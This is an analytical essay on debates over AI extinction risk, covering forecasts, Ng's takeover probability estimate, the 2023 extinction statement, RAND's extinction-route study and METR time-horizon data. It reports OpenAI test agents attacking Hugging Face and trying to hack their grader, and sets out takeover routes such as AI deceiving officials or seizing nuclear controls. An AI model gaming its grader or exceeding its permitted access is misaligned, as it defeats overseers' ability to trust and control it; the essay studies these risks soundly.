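In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of them, or 41%, responded. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that most experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat.

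In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied that Etzioni had never asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. Nick Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore catastrophic climate risks that are more than 25 years away.

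This is the lead-time rule again, and it is a good reply to Etzioni's inference. A date more than 25 years away justifies waiting only if preparation takes much less than 25 years, and his survey had no question about how long preparation would take.

Dafoe and Russell's historical example is weaker. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about what is coming, but one case can't show how often this happens. Dafoe and Russell did not count the technologies that experts dismissed and that never appeared.

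Etzioni's reply in November 2016 was friendly and short. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, insisted that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and left the rest to be settled over time. He did not address lead time. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but was neither urgent nor imminent.

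Etzioni later proposed waiting for warning signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, his canaries included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that pass limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. He thought a program passing the full test would come too late to serve as a warning. He was right to worry about this, and the same concern applies to the other signs. A warning sign is useful only if it appears early enough to leave time to prepare, so anyone who relies on one still has to estimate how long preparation will take.

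### Forecasts in 2026 and Ng's current view

Ng's own dates have moved closer, although they are not all for the same event. In 2015 he spoke of hundreds of years before AI might turn evil and gave no date for human-level AI. Ng's letter *Don't Believe The Hype!* (2025) says that AI that can do any intellectual task a person can is "still decades away or longer". PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026) reports that in February he put it "many decades away" and gave learning to drive a truck and writing a PhD thesis as examples of such tasks.

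Other forecasts range from months to decades. Musk said in January 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, would arrive that year. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects what he calls "powerful AI" in one or two years, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. Fortune (2025) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought AGI was at least a decade away. In a survey published in October 2025, AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. They answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress.

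Some of this disagreement comes from definitions, since a system could be dangerous long before it could do every task more cheaply than a person. The forecasters also have financial interests. Ng accuses AI companies of exaggerating to impress investors and to get regulations that keep out competitors, and he runs AI businesses himself.

The survey's figures make waiting risky, because a remedy that took until 2047 to prepare would have a 50% chance of coming too late. Even someone who thinks Ng is probably right should hesitate to wait. If they see a one-in-four chance that the people who expect dangerous AI within ten years are right, a remedy that takes ten years to prepare already has a one-in-four chance of coming too late, as in the illustration.

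Ng now relies less on timing than on probability. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reported. He had given his reasons to a US Senate forum in December 2023. In Ng's *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he broke an AI takeover within the next hundred years into three steps and guessed the chance of each:

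- A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it: 1 in 100.
- It gains the means to kill everyone: 1 in 100.

These multiply to 1 in 10 million. Ng said the calculation was hypothetical and meant to show a method, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

If Ng is right, it hardly matters when anyone starts. To match malaria charities, $1 billion of AI spending would have to remove a risk of 1 in 41,000, and the whole risk he estimates is far smaller than that. But his figure is very sensitive to the guess for each step. Putting each step at 1 in 10 gives 1 in 1,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Multiplying the steps is also valid only if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Once one leading system has adopted a lethal goal, other systems trained by similar methods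 are more likely to have the same flaw and not stop it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, which is at least a million times Ng's figure for the risk over a century.

### How AI differs from an asteroid

Astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate when an asteroid will arrive, but we have no comparable way to predict when advanced AI will. A worldwide emergency project makes sense when a collision is nearly certain, so this difference weakens the case for one on AI. Russell's milder conclusion, that a distant danger can need attention now, still holds because it doesn't depend on knowing the date.

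Companies build AI because they expect to profit from it, whereas nobody builds an asteroid or profits from its approach. Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Worrying about crowding on Mars seems silly because nobody is moving billions of people there, but Russell thought the comparison failed because companies and governments are spending huge sums to create more capable AI. He suggested comparing this to humanity preparing to move to Mars when nobody has asked what people will breathe, drink or eat there.

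Because people build AI, they can also change when it arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use it well, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*. In the illustration, if the 25% is spread evenly over the ten years, a two-year delay cuts the chance of being too late from 25% to 20%. Delaying AI, unlike delaying an asteroid, has a downside, because patients would wait longer for any cures.

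Preparing to slow AI development also takes time. In *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. If governments wait until they need to slow AI before working out how, they make the mistake of starting in 2068.

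### Whether early work would be aimed at the wrong systems

To deflect an asteroid, engineers have to change its speed or direction enough to make it miss, and they can calculate how much is enough. Nobody can yet say how to make an AI system safe if it is much more capable than people, so the time needed to prepare for one is even harder to estimate than its arrival date. Ng's claim about productivity is strongest here, because early work is wasted if it prepares for systems that nobody ends up building.

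The history of the field partly supports Ng. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the same Senate forum that for most of that history, researchers designed AI systems part by part and could usually predict how they would behave. Developers now train huge networks by making vast numbers of small adjustments, and nobody understands how the resulting systems work inside. In 2019 Russell attributed the danger to machines that pursue a fixed objective people have specified badly. In 2023 he wrote that developers train large language models to imitate people, not to achieve specific objectives, and that nobody can tell what objectives the models pick up. A safety method that depended on reading a machine's objective from its design would be of little use for these models.

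But some of the older ideas have lasted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei says they also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. Russell described this kind of failure in 2019, where a machine pursues its score instead of the task its makers intended, and it appeared in systems quite unlike those of 2015.

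Other preparation, such as legislation, depends less on how the systems work. Transformer points out that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and that California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law for AI developers, until September 2025. Those nearly three years are longer than Amodei expects to have before powerful AI arrives. Legislators might move faster in an emergency, but they can start before engineers know what the dangerous systems will look like.

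Ng no longer says that there is nothing useful to do. In NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he describes the attack on Hugging Face as a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and says that there is important work to do in controlling AI systems. He compares this work to aviation, where engineers never achieved perfect control but made aeroplanes safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. He believes that AI is now in the middle of the same process.

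Repairing failures after they happen is a reasonable plan for cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI could investigate afterwards. Aviation engineers learned a great deal from crashes because the rest of the world survived each one. If nobody could recover from a failure, the fix has to be ready beforehand, so the lead-time rule applies again. Ng can rely on repair alone only if his low estimate of extinction risk is right, or if the early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to the later ones to learn from.

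## The 2023 statement that listed AI with pandemics and nuclear war

Ng now describes warnings of extinction from AI as science fiction. The best known of these warnings is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories think that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...".

The Center for AI Safety explains in the introduction to its *Statement on AI Risk* that experts were already discussing many dangers of AI but found it hard to raise the most severe ones. The Center kept the statement very short to make this easier, and listed the signatories publicly to create "common knowledge", meaning that everyone could see how many others shared the worry.

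The signatories include the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell, Bill Gates, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several AI professors at Chinese universities. Some work on the other dangers in the statement, such as Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

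The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction this century could sign it, and so could someone who expects extinction within ten years. This probably helped the Center collect signatures, but the only argument the sentence gives readers is the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

### What "alongside" asserts

Taken literally, "alongside" puts AI on a list of priorities but doesn't rank it. A doctor can tell a patient to make quitting smoking a priority alongside wearing a seat belt without implying that smoking and driving without a seat belt are equally dangerous. AI belongs on such a list if the danger is large enough, and preventable enough, to justify serious effort.

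The Center's press release made two claims that were stronger than the statement itself. Its headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that AI needs "the same level of effort" as the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. These claims are separate because two equally large dangers can need different amounts of effort. One may be easier to reduce or may already receive more money.

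People who estimate these risks rarely find them equal. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Ng's guess of 1 in 10 million for an AI takeover is ten thousand times lower than Ord's figure for nuclear war. All these numbers are judgements, but it would be a coincidence if the two risks were the same size.

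*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports two polls that put the Center's exact words to other groups. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with them, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. On the literal reading, those who agreed accepted that AI belongs on the list, but did not say that it is as dangerous as nuclear war or that governments should spend as much on it.

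### Why climate change is missing

Climate change is a societal-scale risk, and other lists include it. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, at 85 seconds to midnight. Its *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* names climate change together with nuclear war, the misuse of biotechnology and AI. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American institute that studies security and public policy, examined sudden climate change together with AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets.

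Leaving out climate change therefore looked to some people like a judgement about what matters. In July 2023 the AI researchers Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar wrote in the magazine Noema that giving priority to extinction by AI would probably distract people from more pressing problems, and they mentioned climate change first.

The usual reply is that the sentence is about extinction, and few researchers expect climate change to kill everyone. Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, includes climate change among the new threats to human civilisation, but many people could survive the collapse of civilisation.

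This reply would exclude nuclear war as well. Ord gave nuclear war the same 1 in 1,000, and RAND researchers later concluded that even a war using every warhead would probably leave survivors. The Center can answer more simply that "such as" introduces examples, not a complete list. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock both signed, so they seem to have had no objection.

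### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

Robock has spent much of his career studying nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, cool the Earth and ruin harvests. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than nuclear war.

They object to equating AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. They trace that picture to the early Cold War, before people understood the slower effects of nuclear weapons, and blame all-or-nothing thinking for some of the most dangerous behaviour of the arms race. They see AI instead as a disruption that spreads through systems people depend on, with effects that are hard to predict. As examples of present harm, they cite AI-generated disinformation that makes people distrust each other, social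 media algorithms that polarise them, and mass-produced fake media that weaken their shared sense of what is real.

This is a fair criticism of the press release, but it hardly applies to the statement itself, which doesn't specify how AI would do harm. Nuclear winter also differs from their examples because it has a single cause, so a government can prevent it by preventing nuclear war. The spread of disinformation has no single starting event to prevent. The comparison does show that indirect damage can be worse than direct damage, since famine after a nuclear war could kill far more people than the explosions. But it doesn't explain how distrust and polarisation would lead to deaths on anything like that scale.

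### RAND's search for a way AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, thought pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible than doom from AI, so he proposed a project to work out how AI could cause human extinction. He worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. RAND published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025, and Vermeer described the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

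The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction. They examined three ways AI might do this.

| Route | What AI would have to do | Main obstacle | RAND's finding |
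|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cause the launch of the world's warheads | People are too spread out | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Design, make and spread them, then reach the survivors | Isolated communities | Possible, but the team could not say how likely |
| Geoengineering | Arrange the secret manufacture of very powerful greenhouse gases | Hiding the work from people | A real extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

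AI could not cause human extinction through nuclear war even if it gained control of all the warheads, more than 12,000 of them, held by nine countries. Explosions over the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The team considered three ways AI could bring about such a war: a government could give it a role in nuclear decisions, it could deceive officials with propaganda or false data, or it could break into the control systems.

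Pathogens are more dangerous because they can spread by themselves. Even so, one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 3,000, a pathogen would have to kill all but one person in about 2.7 million. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed almost everyone it infected. But some communities would isolate themselves, and AI would have to find and kill them after the people who ran its power stations had died.

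The team thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because some people could move to habitable places, even near the poles. Some other gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report calling this scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

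To cause extinction by any of the three routes, an AI would need to have that goal, control the necessary physical systems, and be able to persuade or deceive people and keep running without human help. Vermeer concluded that none of the three could happen by accident, but he thought it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. He opposed shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits, but he supported safety research, which would also reduce smaller harms.

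RAND's findings suggest that extinction would be difficult to cause, but they don't show how probable it is. The team gave no probabilities and distrusted forecasts that did, most of which ranged from 0% to 10% by 2100. The team also examined only three routes to extinction, and a single workable scenario would disprove the hypothesis that none exists.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) also objects that whoever takes power by force seldom has to kill everyone. In 1940 German bombs killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control could then kill the survivors by any means and over any length of time. One reader replied that this moves the goalposts, because RAND had set out to study methods of extinction.

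The Observatory is right that taking control might be much easier than killing everyone. Permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. But RAND tested the risk of extinction, which is what the signatories had warned about. Rotterdam is a poor guide to how many deaths an AI would need to cause. Germany had an army in the country to enforce the surrender, whereas an AI would need people or robots to obey it. RAND's four requirements already include persuading people and controlling physical systems.

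### Ranking risks that overlap

In all three of RAND's scenarios, AI kills people through something else, and in two of them that is a pandemic or nuclear war, the other dangers in the 2023 statement. This overlap makes it hard to say which of the listed risks is largest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century is 3%, the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI is 2%, and half of the AI catastrophes would be pandemics. The combined chance is 4% rather than 5%, because adding the two figures counts the pandemics caused by AI twice.

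Preventing people from making dangerous pathogens would reduce both AI risk and pandemic risk, so a donor can fund it without first deciding which matters more. Vermeer likewise recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics to reduce extinction risk, whether or not AI is the cause.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon but is making people more likely to start one. If so, a forecaster who attributes every such war to human decisions will underestimate the harm AI does.

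Oren Etzioni treated AI and pandemics as alternatives when Broad and Metz of the New York Times asked him about them in September 2026 for *AI could possibly end humanity*. He said that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping a laboratory and killing millions of people, it was "no contest", and he would choose the virus. That ranking is reasonable if AI could only kill people directly. But the same week, Anthropic said it had stopped several scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons, which suggests that AI might help to make a virus that later escapes.

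James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told the newspaper that people tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones. For example, they worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous. He thought people were very concerned about AI because they don't understand it or feel in control of it.

Hammitt's explanation may well be right, but we can't tell from it whether the fear is excessive. We know that people fear flying too much because we can compare their fear with accident records. No such record exists for extinction by AI. Familiarity can also make people worry too little, as it does with driving.

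Broad and Metz's own example shows how easily a comparison of dangers can go wrong. They write that a gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life on Earth, but distributing it is nearly all of the difficulty. Anthrax very rarely spreads between people, so an attacker would have to deliver it to all 8.2 billion of them, including the isolated communities that made extinction so hard in RAND's study.

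Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when effective altruists there were developing many of the ideas behind the fear of AI. He thinks too many people now interpret every event to fit a story that is over a decade old. The story may still be true, but its origin affects how much a long list of signatures proves, because a hundred people persuaded by the same argument provide much less evidence than a hundred who reached the same conclusion independently.

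### Whether the warning distracts people from present harms

In 2015, Dylan Matthews complained that AI risk was drawing effective altruists away from helping the poor. After the 2023 statement, critics objected that it was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing. An editorial in Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, said that calling hypothetical harms more important shifts money and legislators' attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it would not rule out a catastrophe.

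Some of these critics suspected the companies' motives. Nature argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies because it hinders regulation of present harms. The suspicion was understandable, since the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the statement. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, also warned that speculative predictions could draw attention away from nearer problems. Technology executives took both sides, so we cannot tell from their companies' interests which side is right.

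The claim of distraction could mean that people care less about present harms after hearing about extinction, that donors give less money to reduce those harms, or that legislators spend less time on them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first possibility experimentally in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They surveyed 10,800 people in three studies between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

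Participants in the experiment saw five headlines with short introductory texts, either about extinction and other catastrophes, about AI's present harms, or about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

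The table gives the changes in average ratings that Hoes and Gilardi attributed to the headlines about extinction. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing such a large difference if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the study's many comparisons. Researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
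|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
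| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Six of the seven results for present harms are increases, though only one of the increases is statistically significant. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

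The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Distraction would produce this pattern, because people would think bias and job losses matter less after reading about extinction. But the larger Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. Its figures imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a fall as large as 0.42. The difference may be due to chance, or to participants rating one present harm each in Study 2 but all of them in Study 3.

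Emma Hoes said in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not years of news coverage, research budgets or how legislators spent their time, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on institutions as an open question. Rating scales also let a participant give both bias and extinction ten out of ten, while a minister with one vacancy to fill has to choose between them.

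*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, did make people choose between messages about AI. In October 2025 it tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly. Existential risk scored lowest overall, and it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, who liked it more than most groups did.

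Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand stronger AI policy, so they were looking for messages that would move people to act. Their results suggest that warnings of extinction are a poor way to start a mass movement. They also make it less likely that such warnings distract the public from concerns about jobs and children, since most people find those subjects more compelling. An earlier survey in five countries had found that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. That ranking is compatible with 70% agreeing with the Center's sentence, because people can agree that something should be a priority without giving up anything else.

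Weapons may have done better than extinction because people can picture them. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that helped change public opinion. Many viewers had lived through the Second World War, and nearly all had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI catastrophe. By naming pandemics and nuclear war, the Center gave readers something familiar to imagine, although readers can't learn from either what an AI catastrophe would look like.

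Public interest in AI's present harms persisted after the warnings of spring 2023, perhaps because the dispute drew attention to both sides. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. Several well-known critics of talk about extinction, including the linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

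Funding for work on present harms also continued after the statement. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. It also increased its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group that studies present harms. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. The sums might have been larger without the warnings, and a few grants made within months of the statement are weak evidence about later years.

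The evidence from governments is more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction risk, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms. That may have been a sensible division of labour, but it left ministers less time during the two-day summit to discuss harms such as bias.

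Environmental policy offers a longer record. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some people have asked whether concern about climate change drew attention away from it. Over the past three decades, as governments discussed the climate more, the share of deaths from air pollution fell in rich and middle-income countries but not in the poorest. Concern about climate change evidently did not prevent this improvement, but it may have slowed it. Nobody can observe how quickly the air would have improved if governments had not discussed the climate.

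Almost all of this evidence concerns competition between different harms from AI. The complaint in Noema was about AI competing with other problems, such as climate change and pandemics. The argument was that institutions have limited attention and people copy one another in deciding what to attend to, so a new priority can push out an old one even when nobody intends it. To test that, someone would have to find out whether governments cut their pandemic or climate work after taking up AI, and by how much.

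Even if the warning were proven to have shifted attention, that would not settle whether it was a mistake. Moving some officials from work on bias to work on extinction risk could be an excellent decision if the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 10, but it would waste their time if the chance is 1 in 10 million. People who call the warning a "distraction" assume that extinction risk deserves less attention than problems like bias, which is what the two sides disagree about.

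## COVID-19 as a lesson about early warnings

The Center for AI Safety listed AI alongside pandemics without explaining what the two have in common. A more specific comparison likens AI today to COVID-19 in February 2020. The virus was already spreading fast, but most people in Europe and America ignored it until their offices and schools closed in March. On this view, anyone can see AI's growth, but few people take it seriously.

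The best-known version of this comparison is *Something big is happening in AI* by Matt Shumer (2026), who runs the AI company OthersideAI. Shumer recalled that stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd in February 2020, and that the world then changed completely over about three weeks. He thought AI had reached the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19. His main evidence came from his own job, where he could describe an app to an AI system, leave for four hours and come back to find it finished. He expected people in law, finance, medicine and other office work to have the same experience within about one to five years.

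Shumer was writing about jobs, not extinction. He advised readers to spend an hour a day using AI, build up savings and be careful about new debt. That advice makes sense if AI keeps getting better at office work. Anyone who uses the same COVID-19 comparison to warn of AI risk also has to show that better AI will lead to very large harm, which Shumer doesn't argue.

Two American policy researchers, Chilson and Frazier (2026), replied in *Something big is happening in AI* that the comparison is itself harmful, because an essay that opens with a pandemic is bound to frighten people, and frightened people press legislators to restrict a useful technology. They want governments instead to help more people use AI, for example with tax credits for training. Their objection resembles Barnett's complaint that people choose comparisons for the feelings they produce. But Shumer told his readers to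 use AI every day rather than avoid it, and a frightening comparison can still be accurate.

### Why fast growth looks small at first

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its size after a time *t* is

starting size × 2^(*t* ÷ doubling time).

If cases of a disease double every three days, an outbreak of 100 cases doubles ten times in 30 days and reaches about 102,000. On day 15 there are only 3,200 cases, or 3% of the final number. Someone who expects the next 15 days to add as many cases as the first 15 will predict a total of about 6,300, which is about a sixteenth of the true number.

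The usual evidence that AI is growing in this way comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time a person needs. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the tasks the system can do, not how long it can work alone.

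*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The original, longer version of Shumer's essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, cites a doubling time of four to seven months.

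| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 131 days | 7 times |
| 4 months | 8 times |
| 89 days | 17 times |

A system with a horizon of 16 hours would reach a month of full-time human work, about 167 hours, in ten months at the fastest of these rates and two years at the slowest.

Even at the fastest rate, AI's time horizon grows far more slowly than an epidemic. Waiting a week multiplies the number of cases by five if they double every three days, but adds only 4% to a time horizon that doubles every four months. Ten doublings of the horizon take more than three years. So governments don't have to act within days, as they did in March 2020. But they need years to write some laws, and a year's delay would multiply the horizon by eight.

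### How far to trust the time horizon

Since May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot. The choice of tasks also affects results for weaker systems. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the second.

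The human completion times may also be a source of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for uncertainty in them might lower the best systems' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. With a four-month doubling time, a 30% reduction would put those systems only about two months behind where they appear to be, and a 60% reduction about five months behind. But if the error mostly affects the newest systems, it has also made recent growth look faster than it was.

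*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best systems of 2025 scored, and that the topics of these tasks were public. An AI company could therefore raise its score by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally. One reader answered that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. This is a good defence of the long-run trend, but it gives less support to the 89-day figure, which depends on the newest systems.

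Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, also criticized Shumer in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* for not mentioning that METR counts 50% success as enough, or that its tasks are about coding. He is right that a person who has to check every result can't walk away for four hours. But the growth doesn't depend on the 50% threshold, because METR finds a very similar trend at 80%.

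A system that often fails can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. In practice, repetition helps less. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks close to its time horizon, it always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at the mixed tasks has a 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success on about two thirds of all such tasks.

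The restriction to software matters more for some jobs than others. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer. If those horizons also double every four months, they are about two years behind those for software. Some physical work is further behind, since the same note gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

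### How AI differs from a spreading virus

Case counts in February 2020 measured harm directly. Testing missed many infections, but each infection was an illness, and a fairly stable share of infected people died a few weeks later. A thousand times as many infections therefore meant roughly a thousand times as many deaths. An AI system's time horizon measures its performance on tasks, most of which are useful, so a horizon eight times as long does not imply eight times the damage.

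It doesn't even imply eight times the useful work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. Marcus also mentions another METR study, in which programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. That study tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones but a good reason not to rely on one programmer's account of his Monday.

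Better AI makes some harms possible. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could do so because they were good at breaking into computers. But the comparison with February 2020 supports a warning about AI risk only if someone can show how often such abilities lead to harm and how large the harm is. Epidemiologists could estimate both for COVID-19 within weeks.

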